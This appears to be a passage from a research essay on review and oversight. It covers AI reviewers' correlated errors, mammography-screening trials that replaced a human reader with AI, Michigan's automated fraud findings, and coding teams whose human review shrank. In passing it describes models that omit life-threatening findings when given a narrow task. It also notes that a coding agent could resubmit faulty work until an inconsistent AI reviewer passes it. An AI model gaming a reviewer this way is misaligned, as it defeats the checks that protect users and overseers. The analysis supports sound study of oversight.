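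Consulting more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a reviewer who looked more closely whenever the models disagreed would have checked nearly every error, along with many correct answers.

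In written reviews, AI reviewers also raise the same points as each other more often than humans do. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. Some of that overlap is harmless, since two good reviewers should both notice a serious flaw. But three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the specific criticisms that the human reviewers had made, although they commented on 83% of the same parts of the papers. Replacing just one human reviewer made little difference to coverage, since an AI reviewer covered 27% of another human's criticisms and a second human covered 26%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human had raised.

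### Dangers outside the question

A reviewer can also miss a fault because someone asked it to look for a different one. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules did not report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tests whether AI models make similar omissions.

Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of scans, each with a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. When he asked four models for all significant findings, they reported the life-threatening one almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The two OpenAI models completed the requested work-up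 in about nine in ten cases, so they would have scored well on a test of the nodule report alone.

More capable models did not always do better. In a smaller set of 24 cases, GPT-5 gave only nine usable answers to the narrow request, and none mentioned the danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely or never mentioned it. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83% of cases, and in 96% even when the instructions forbade mentioning other findings.

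One could object that a model that leaves out other findings is just following instructions. Shin replies that people in the human experiments also miss the gorilla because of the task they were given. That is a fair reply about the outcome, since a patient is no safer because the model was following instructions. But the remedy may differ, because a person may not have noticed the gorilla at all, whereas the model can report the danger as soon as someone asks a broader question.

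Shin tried this by giving a second model the same description and asking what the first report had left out. The second model recovered every omitted finding and raised three false alerts in 24 cases without a hidden danger. The description already stated the danger in words, which made the test easier than reading an actual scan, where a model would have to detect the danger first. Still, a team that asks an AI reviewer to look only for security flaws could easily add a second pass with an open question.

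### Accepting a tool's reassurance

AI reviewers often work with other automated checks, and can defer to them much as people do. *Trusting the Tool* tested this with static analysers, programs that examine code without running it. It gave eleven AI configurations pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, along with notes from an analyser. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that a check in the repaired code was missing.

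False reassurance did the most harm, lowering the share of flawed functions that the models detected by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it. One model, deepseek-chat, correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because an alarm led it to look for the safety check and find it. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false reassurance in only 28%. Similarly, in Taib and colleagues' mammogram study, the software's failure to mark a cancer hurt the radiologists more than its false prompts did.

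The models could usually have caught the false reassurance. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat to check each note against the code, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms. More sceptical wording in the original instructions seemed to help at first, but the best version failed in a second sample. It worked better to have the model check every note first, then review the code with a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On new examples, deepseek-chat then caught 66% of flaws under false reassurance, up from 54%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model's six-point gain was not statistically significant.

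The effect also varied between models. False notes of either kind hardly affected one model that flagged nearly everything as flawed, but flagging that much is poor protection because it would overwhelm a team with false alarms.

### Judgement and consistency

Whether code contains an error usually has a definite answer, but many reviewers must decide which of two reasonable proposals is better. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. That is about 55 pairs, only nine more than expected by chance. In a rerun by Sarah Wang in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Newer models have improved rapidly at finding errors, but these results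 show no similar progress in choosing between research ideas, though a modest improvement would be hard to detect with so few pairs.

Even on easy questions, a model that is right once may be wrong the next time. Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a concern when AI reviewers must read charts or scans.

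Inconsistency matters most when an author can ask for another review. Suppose an AI reviewer catches a particular fault 90% of the time, independently on each try. If the author or a coding agent resubmits the same faulty work until it passes, it has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing within five tries.

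## Breast screening: trials that replaced a human reader with AI

Breast screening offers the best measurements so far of what happens when AI takes over from a human checker. Radiologists read very large numbers of mammograms under fixed rules. Screening programmes also usually learn which cancers they missed, while a journal may never learn which errors its reviewers missed. This is because most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, and a cancer registry records the diagnosis.

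### Double reading and arbitration

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, a third radiologist decides (arbitration) or two radiologists settle the case at a consensus meeting. Danish readers don't see each other's verdicts, but in the Skåne region of Sweden the second reader sees the first one's assessment. In Córdoba, Spain, either reader can recall a woman without arbitration, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*.

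Screening with a second reader catches many more cancers. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that first readers in southern Denmark caught 63.7% of cancers, while double reading with arbitration caught 73.9% with almost the same specificity. In the Australian state of Victoria, the average radiologist caught 66.3% and the whole system caught 79.8%, according to *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* by Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues. If two readers at the Australian level missed cancers independently, together they would notice about 89%. Arbitrators in Victoria rejected few real cancers, so most of the gap between 89% and 79.8% must come from cancers that both readers missed.

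AI can be used in this process in several ways. In triage, it scores every scan, and the score determines whether one or two radiologists read it. As an independent second reader, it replaces one radiologist, and a person still arbitrates disagreements. It can also read low-risk scans without any radiologist seeing them.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested AI triage in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Only 172 of the women who came for screening declined to take part.

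Transpara, a commercial program, scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were told to read the scan before switching on the marks. They were also told to recall women whose scans scored in the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously false.

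Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, explain that they showed radiologists the AI's risk scores to exploit the low-prevalence effect. Radiologists should miss fewer cancers when they know that a scan is high-risk, and raise fewer false alarms when they know that it is low-risk. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 scans that scored 10, compared with about one in 1,000 of the others.

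Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) published the detection and workload figures in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (*The Lancet*, January 2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

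| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

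Radiologists in MASAI's AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false positives. The trial removed the second radiologist from more than nine in ten scans and also gave the remaining one the AI's scores and marks, so the results don't show how much the triage, the scores and the marks each contributed. The study supports doing without most second readings, but in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Gommers says it "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", because a radiologist still read every scan.

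### Why "12% fewer" is not a proven reduction

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a woman's screening result was clear and before her next screening, or within two years of her last scheduled one. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Their number is the usual measure of what a programme misses, though an imperfect one, because some tumours grow quickly after a scan that was truly clear. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) describes a re-examination of 119 such cases from a Swiss programme. Radiologists who looked back at the earlier scans saw signs of cancer in only 37 cases (31%), so even a perfect reader would probably have caught only a minority of these cancers at screening.

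MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking the saving in work into account. That choice was a value judgement as much as a statistical one. At the control group's rate, the margin would have allowed about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for nearly halving the radiologists' reading.

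The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading narrowly passed the test, which required the upper end of the interval to be below 1.20. To prove a reduction, the upper end would have had to be below 1.00. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", but the difference was only 11 cases (82 in the AI group against 93 in the control group). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 20 mm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and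 colleagues report them only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity was calculated as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the control group. Most of the improvement came from the extra cancers found at screening rather than from the drop in interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

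Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of the difference may be chance, and some may be cancers that AI helped radiologists find early and that would otherwise have been diagnosed after the two years of follow-up. The rest may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers (those that have not spread beyond the duct where they began), which is evidence against much overdiagnosis. But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased most, from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds should help settle this, because early detection should leave fewer advanced cancers to find.

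### Letting AI clear scans alone

The AITIC trial in Córdoba covered 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. An AI system, Transpara, cleared the scans it classed as low-risk, about two-thirds of the total, without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *Nature Medicine* published the results in March 2026, and Allegretto describes them in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

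Compared with standard double reading, this cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Each extra cancer found therefore came with about seven extra recalls, six of them false alarms. That is roughly the programme's usual ratio, since about 13% of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis under either method. The increases came from ordinary mammograms. Detection and recall rates were stable for tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers.

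In early data from MASAI, which used the same version of the software, low-risk scans (scores of 1 to 7) made up 76% of the AI group's scans but contained only 6 of the 244 cancers found. This suggests that leaving those scans unread would have saved the radiologists another two-thirds of their readings and missed six cancers in 40,000 women.

That estimate may be too low because it counts only the cancers that a single radiologist noticed, about one in every 5,000 scans, and people often miss targets that rare. AITIC's detection figures also don't show how many women each method wrongly cleared, which would require a count of interval cancers.

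### Which reader the AI replaces

The remaining design uses AI as an independent second reader. The main prospective evidence comes from the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Sweden, in which radiologists and AI read the same women's scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The review also pools ScreenTrustCAD with MASAI and a Korean study, but advises against using the pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

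The effect of using AI also depends on which radiologist it replaces. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, ran a commercial AI system on 249,402 Danish scans that two radiologists had already read, then estimated the results if the AI had replaced one of them. Replacing the first reader made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. Replacing the second reader lowered sensitivity by 1.58 percentage points, or about 30 cancers. The software and its threshold were the same in both cases, but the second readers in this region were more experienced and more accurate. Replacing the more expensive reader might therefore remove the more accurate one.

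In a third simulation, the AI cleared the lowest-risk scans and recalled the highest-risk women by itself, and two radiologists read only the half in between. Sensitivity rose by 1.33 percentage points. But Danish guidelines did not allow a programme to replace both readers, so Elhakim and colleagues considered replacing the first reader more practical.

Simulations like these assume that people would have made the same decisions if they had been working with an AI. Frazer and colleagues relaxed that assumption after first simulating several designs on 149,105 Australian screening visits, with radiologists who ignored the AI's output.

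| Design | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists with arbitration | 79.8% | 96.0% | – |
| AI as second reader | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% |
| AI alone decides the clearest cases | 81.7% | 96.6% | −81% |
| AI triage to one or two radiologists | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% |
| AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | −100% |

As a simple model of automation bias, they then made the simulated radiologists switch to the AI's verdict in some of the cases where the two disagreed, whether or not the AI was right. When AI was the second reader, deference lowered sensitivity, because only the arbitrator saw the AI's output. If the arbitrator always sides with the AI, the final decision is always the AI's and the two human opinions have no effect. But arbitrators could defer in roughly 30% of disagreements before sensitivity fell below that of ordinary double reading.

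The same deference helped radiologists working alone. The average radiologist caught 66.3% of cancers and the AI caught 75.0%, so switching to the AI's verdict improved the result more often than it worsened it. But no version of the single-reader design matched two radiologists with arbitration. The Korean study in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also suggests that AI helps single readers. In a programme where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support was associated with 5.70 cancers found per 1,000 women, compared with 5.01 without it, and no significant change in recalls.

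Triage's sensitivity depended most on how radiologists used the AI. If they ignored it, sensitivity fell 2.6 points below that of double reading, because most scans had one reader instead of two. To make up this loss, radiologists had to accept the AI's correction in 15% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. If they deferred to the AI only when it was wrong, sensitivity could drop to about 73%.

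In MASAI, which used triage, sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher than with double reading. The software and the screening programmes differed between the studies, so the comparison is rough, but the Swedish radiologists probably gained much more from the AI's advice than they lost. This doesn't contradict the experiment in which wrong prompts led British readers to miss cancers, because the researchers there picked scans that the software often got wrong.

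### Why these replacements worked

Before the trial, the Swedish researchers knew from earlier studies of the same software version that 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10. That allowed them to assign the second radiologist to the scans where most of the cancers were. They also decided beforehand that they could halt the trial if detection in the AI group fell to 3 per 1,000. They checked this after 80,000 women and monitored the recall rate throughout.

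Radiologists also kept the final decision on the scans that the program ranked in the top 1% for risk. They were told to recall all of these women except those whose scans were obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39%. If they had recalled all of them, false positives would have risen sharply. When the software failed to produce a score, as it did for 0.7% of scans, the women got ordinary double reading.

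Finally, the researchers could identify cancers missed at screening by linking women's records to a cancer registry. Few other kinds of review have anything like that registry. A software team may never trace a failure to the change that caused it, and a person who is wrongly refused a benefit may not appeal.

This feedback is slow, however, and requires a very large number of women. The trial's final results came out more than three years after the last woman joined. At the Swedish rate, a clinic that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about 35 interval cancers among them, give or take six by chance. A 20% rise would add seven, which the clinic could easily mistake for chance variation.

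### What could change after a trial

MASAI's radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they worked without AI in about half their sessions, which kept them in practice. A programme that adopts the system for everyone has no control group, and its radiologists may rarely read a scan unaided. One study of colonoscopy suggests that doctors' unaided detection can decline within months.

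Radiologists' trust in the AI may also change over time. The AI group found 20% more cancers than the control group among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to work with the system and perhaps trusted it more. More trust helps as long as radiologists still look at the scan, but Lång and colleagues warned that good trial results could lead to over-reliance.

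The software will change as well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it was no better at picking out the interval cancers they had missed (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). The update would roughly halve the number of screen-detected cancers among scans that only one radiologist reads, which could make that radiologist less likely to notice the few that remain. Lång and colleagues planned to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers could test later versions against known outcomes.

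Routine screening services also have computer problems. In the Scottish study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an old coding error kept the scans of 29% of the women from reaching the AI, and the AI left 10% of the scans it did receive unread because they fell outside its criteria. A department with just enough radiologists for MASAI's method would have about 79% more readings to do if the software stopped and the department had to return to double reading.

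MASAI used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single centre, in a country that recalls few women. Programmes with less experienced readers may get different results. Results may differ more in screening for other diseases, because the disease may be more common, a false alarm may lead to a riskier procedure, or the patient may not return in time for a miss to be discovered. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. To cut radiologists' work as MASAI did, a programme there would have to let AI clear some scans alone.

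## What happens when reviewers are cut or outnumbered

The Swedish screening trial withdrew the second radiologist from most scans, but the researchers chose which scans to leave to one reader and counted the cancers that got through. Organisations that cut review to save money, or that produce more work than their reviewers can read, often do neither. Both changes squeeze review in the same way:

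minutes per item = reviewer hours × 60 ÷ items.

Suppose five reviewers each have six hours a day for review, which is 1,800 minutes in all.

| Reviewers | Items a day | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 18 |
| 4 | 100 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 200 | 9 |
| 4 | 200 | 7.2 |

Doubling the items has the same effect as dismissing half the reviewers, though a manager may see the first as a gain in productivity and only the second as a risk. The team would need ten reviewers to get back to 18 minutes with 200 items.

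The nine-minute figure is an average. A team can read everything faster, study some items and approve the rest without checking them, let a queue build up, or work longer hours. Nine minutes may be plenty for a small change. But in the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the silent defect as on tasks where they missed it. Part of that gap may be the time they spent fixing the defects they found.

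### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to people claiming benefits. One aim, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, was to save money by eliminating more than 400 workers, about a third of the staff. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency had laid off 400 people the year before. Soon after the launch, the number of people suspected of fraud grew fivefold. If the staff who handled fraud had also shrunk by a third, they would have had about 13% as much time for each suspected case as before, or four minutes instead of half an hour. In most cases, though, the program made the decision and staff spent no time on it.

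A federal judge described the program in 2020 as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". As the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* explains, it followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had set:

- When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire.
- If no answer came within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it found that the claimant had committed fraud on purpose. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional.
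- The claimant then had 30 days to appeal. After that, the program demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and it could go on to intercept tax refunds.

One plaintiff, Patti Cahoo, faced a bill of $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. The agency had posted the questionnaire to her online account ten months after her benefits ended, and she said she hadn't known about it.

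The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015 and later reviewed its earlier ones. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results, which exclude 4,955 cases already settled on appeal.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
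| Program first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

An often-quoted earlier figure of 93%, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), came from a partial review.

The gap of 41 percentage points may not reflect only the effect of having a person involved, because cases were not randomly assigned to investigators and the two groups may have differed from the start. The staff also applied the same logic trees as the program, so a person who followed the rules had to find fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered.

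It is also unclear how much the staff did in some cases. The file of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, shows that a staff member opened the fraud cases, but it attributes the decisions to "batch", the label for automatic steps. The final steps took several seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A witness for the agency nevertheless said that an examiner had made the findings.

Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, they had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down an interim batch of 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. The agency reversed 47.5% of them, and 72% of those reversals happened because the agency had averaged a person's wages over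 a whole quarter, which made it look as if they had been working during weeks of unemployment. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Another 15% of the reversals came after claimants provided information that the original decision-maker did not have.

About 34,000 unsound fraud findings took effect with nobody deciding them. When staff were involved but applied the same rules, nearly half of the findings were still unsound. We can't tell from these figures how many a reviewer who was free to disagree would have stopped. CSG, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to have the program only recommend decisions and an examiner review each one. But under that plan, an examiner who disagreed with the program would have needed a manager's approval. This was a poor design for a check on the program, because disagreeing would have taken more work than agreeing.

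Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the remaining plaintiffs' claims, but did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were unlawful (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

### From two operators to one

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group used to test its self-driving cars on public roads with two people in each car. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and stood ready to take over. The other sat alongside with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017 the company gave both jobs to one person. A new tablet had made the note-taking simpler, and with only one operator per car the company could put more cars on the road.

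About five months later, on March 18, 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other. It identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed to then hold back hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take control.

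The operator was streaming a video on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She was working in conditions under which people monitor automation poorly in experiments. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times with the automation in control. However, watching a video is more deliberate than letting one's attention drift, and the company's rules forbade using a phone. The NTSB concluded that Uber had neither adequately recognised the risk of complacency nor developed effective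 measures against it.

The company also had a camera facing the operator in each car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible violation. In the recordings they did watch between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The move to one operator per car weakened these checks, because they depended largely on reports and an operator working alone has no colleague to notice and report phone use. The NTSB also thought that a second operator would have reminded the Tempe operator of her duties.

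Nobody knows whether a second operator would have prevented the crash, since that person might have been looking at a laptop. The NTSB concluded only that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more work and took away a layer of redundancy. Uber had removed another layer by switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking system during automated driving, because the system's radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo, the car's maker, simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and the braking system avoided the collision in 17.

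When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had restored the second operator and explicitly required that person to watch the road as well. It had also kept Volvo's automatic braking on and installed a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

### A company that doubled its output

In software, reviewers are often overstretched because there is more work to review rather than because there are fewer reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

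| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Labelled as AI-written | almost none | about 90% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

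Output per developer rose 2.09-fold. He and colleagues compared developers with themselves before and after they started using AI, and attribute a roughly 1.5-fold rise to each developer's own use of it. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Unless reviewers spent more hours reviewing, they had about half as much time for each one, but the company's records don't show how long anybody spent reading. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the time per line probably fell by more than half.

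The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve without comment after reading sound work carefully, or without reading it at all. The number of pull requests with no human review grew fastest, increasing ninefold. For every 100 pull requests the team produced before the surge, it later produced about 310, and the number without human review rose from 11 to 99.

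Human review also became slower where it still happened. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers needed longer to understand them, not that they had more faults. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests later fell, but mainly because more of them bypassed human review. Late in the period, the company began to let some merge with only an AI review and an automatic approval.

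AI reviewers also create work for people, because somebody has to judge their comments. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. The survey results do not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of coping with more code. The paper's interviews suggest that teams turn to AI reviewers because the volume of code has already grown.

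A few people may account for much of the unreviewed work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it seems to come from a few very productive people. The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower than other contributors' in early 2024, at about 50%, before coding agents were in use.

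### Why the share of reverts did not rise

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of reverts, or changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as human review declined. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

The missing reviews may not have been stopping many serious faults. Even before the surge, reviewers approved half of all pull requests without comment, and tests and AI reviewers may have caught most of what the remaining reviewers used to find. If so, the company lost little protection when it doubled its output.

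Alternatively, reverts may be the wrong thing to count. A team reverts a change only if somebody notices the fault and finds it easier to undo the change than to repair it. A slow leak of customer data or a design that makes the next feature harder to build may never lead to a revert. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or faults in the new AI-written code.

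The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests holds steady or falls. Reverts per developer rose by 40%. If a group of developers had made 1,000 pull requests with 20 reverts, they would now make 1,800 with 28. The share would fall from 2% to about 1.6%, even though eight more changes were bad enough to undo.

He and colleagues seem right to conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that they cannot rule out slower harm. The first reading requires evidence that the changes no person reviewed were sound, and nobody collected it. The company could get some by having an engineer thoroughly read a random sample of those changes.

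### Permission prompts and senior approval

Coding agents also create small review tasks when they ask users for permission before deleting a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these prompts.

That figure alone doesn't show carelessness. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9%. The more important measure is the share of harmful requests that people refuse, which can't be worked out from the overall approval rate. There are reasons to expect that share to be low, though. Harmful requests are rare, and people tend to miss rare targets. Some of the AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described approving commands without examining them, and one said that a long exchange with an agent could stay mindless when it consisted mostly of answers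 like "yes" and "no". Someone who runs five agents that each ask 20 questions an hour has, on average, at most 36 seconds for each question.

Some firms have responded to problems by giving their best reviewers more work. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed parts of the report and said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools. Such a rule concentrates reviews on fewer people. If half of the 200 daily items in the earlier example needed approval from one senior reviewer who had six hours a day for the task, each item would get 3.6 minutes.

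### Should people still read the code?

If people cannot read all the code, one response is to stop requiring them to review it. The programmer William Martin (2026) argues for this from his own practice in *Human PR Review Is Next*. He started from the rule "I will not read a line of this code" and asked what would have to replace the reading. In his approach, automatic rules block faults common in AI code, such as duplication and meaningless tests. Different AI models then review each change with different information, one seeing only the changed lines, another the whole project and a third only the specification. The agent fixes what they find, and the cycle repeats. Martin writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished program as a user would. For a service that reports live football scores, he would check whether the scores match the game, whether passwords leak into the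 logs and whether answers arrive within 200 milliseconds.

Martin argues that human review never guaranteed bug-free software, and that in his experience most of it concerned style and other developers' egos. Extra passes by an AI reviewer cost little. Bugs also matter less when an agent can fix them as fast as it made them.

He concedes that "It isn't safe to stop reading code" and accepts more downtime in exchange for speed. He also acknowledges that several models can all approve the wrong thing if the specification is wrong. Review was also how programmers learned the code and kept up with one another's work, and he says teams must now find another way to do that.

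Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, give more weight to that last point. They argue that effective review depends on whether the author of a change wrote down the reason for it, whether the right person sees it, and whether the team records what it learned. They propose that AI agents help at every stage but that people make the main decisions, so that someone understands the change and is responsible for it. They also cite a study in which reviewers with AI help found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. Their paper proposes this arrangement without testing it, and Martin's essay describes one person's work, so neither offers evidence that its arrangement lets fewer faults through.

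The two sides partly agree. Kamalı and colleagues also expect reviewers to move from inspecting code by hand to supervising agents, and Martin also keeps a person in charge of what the software is for. They differ on whether anyone needs to understand how a change works before it takes effect. Tests catch only the kinds of problems that somebody thought to check for. In the coding-agent experiment, participants missed most of the defects that had passed the automatic checks, even though they could see the code. This counts against relying on either tests or people.

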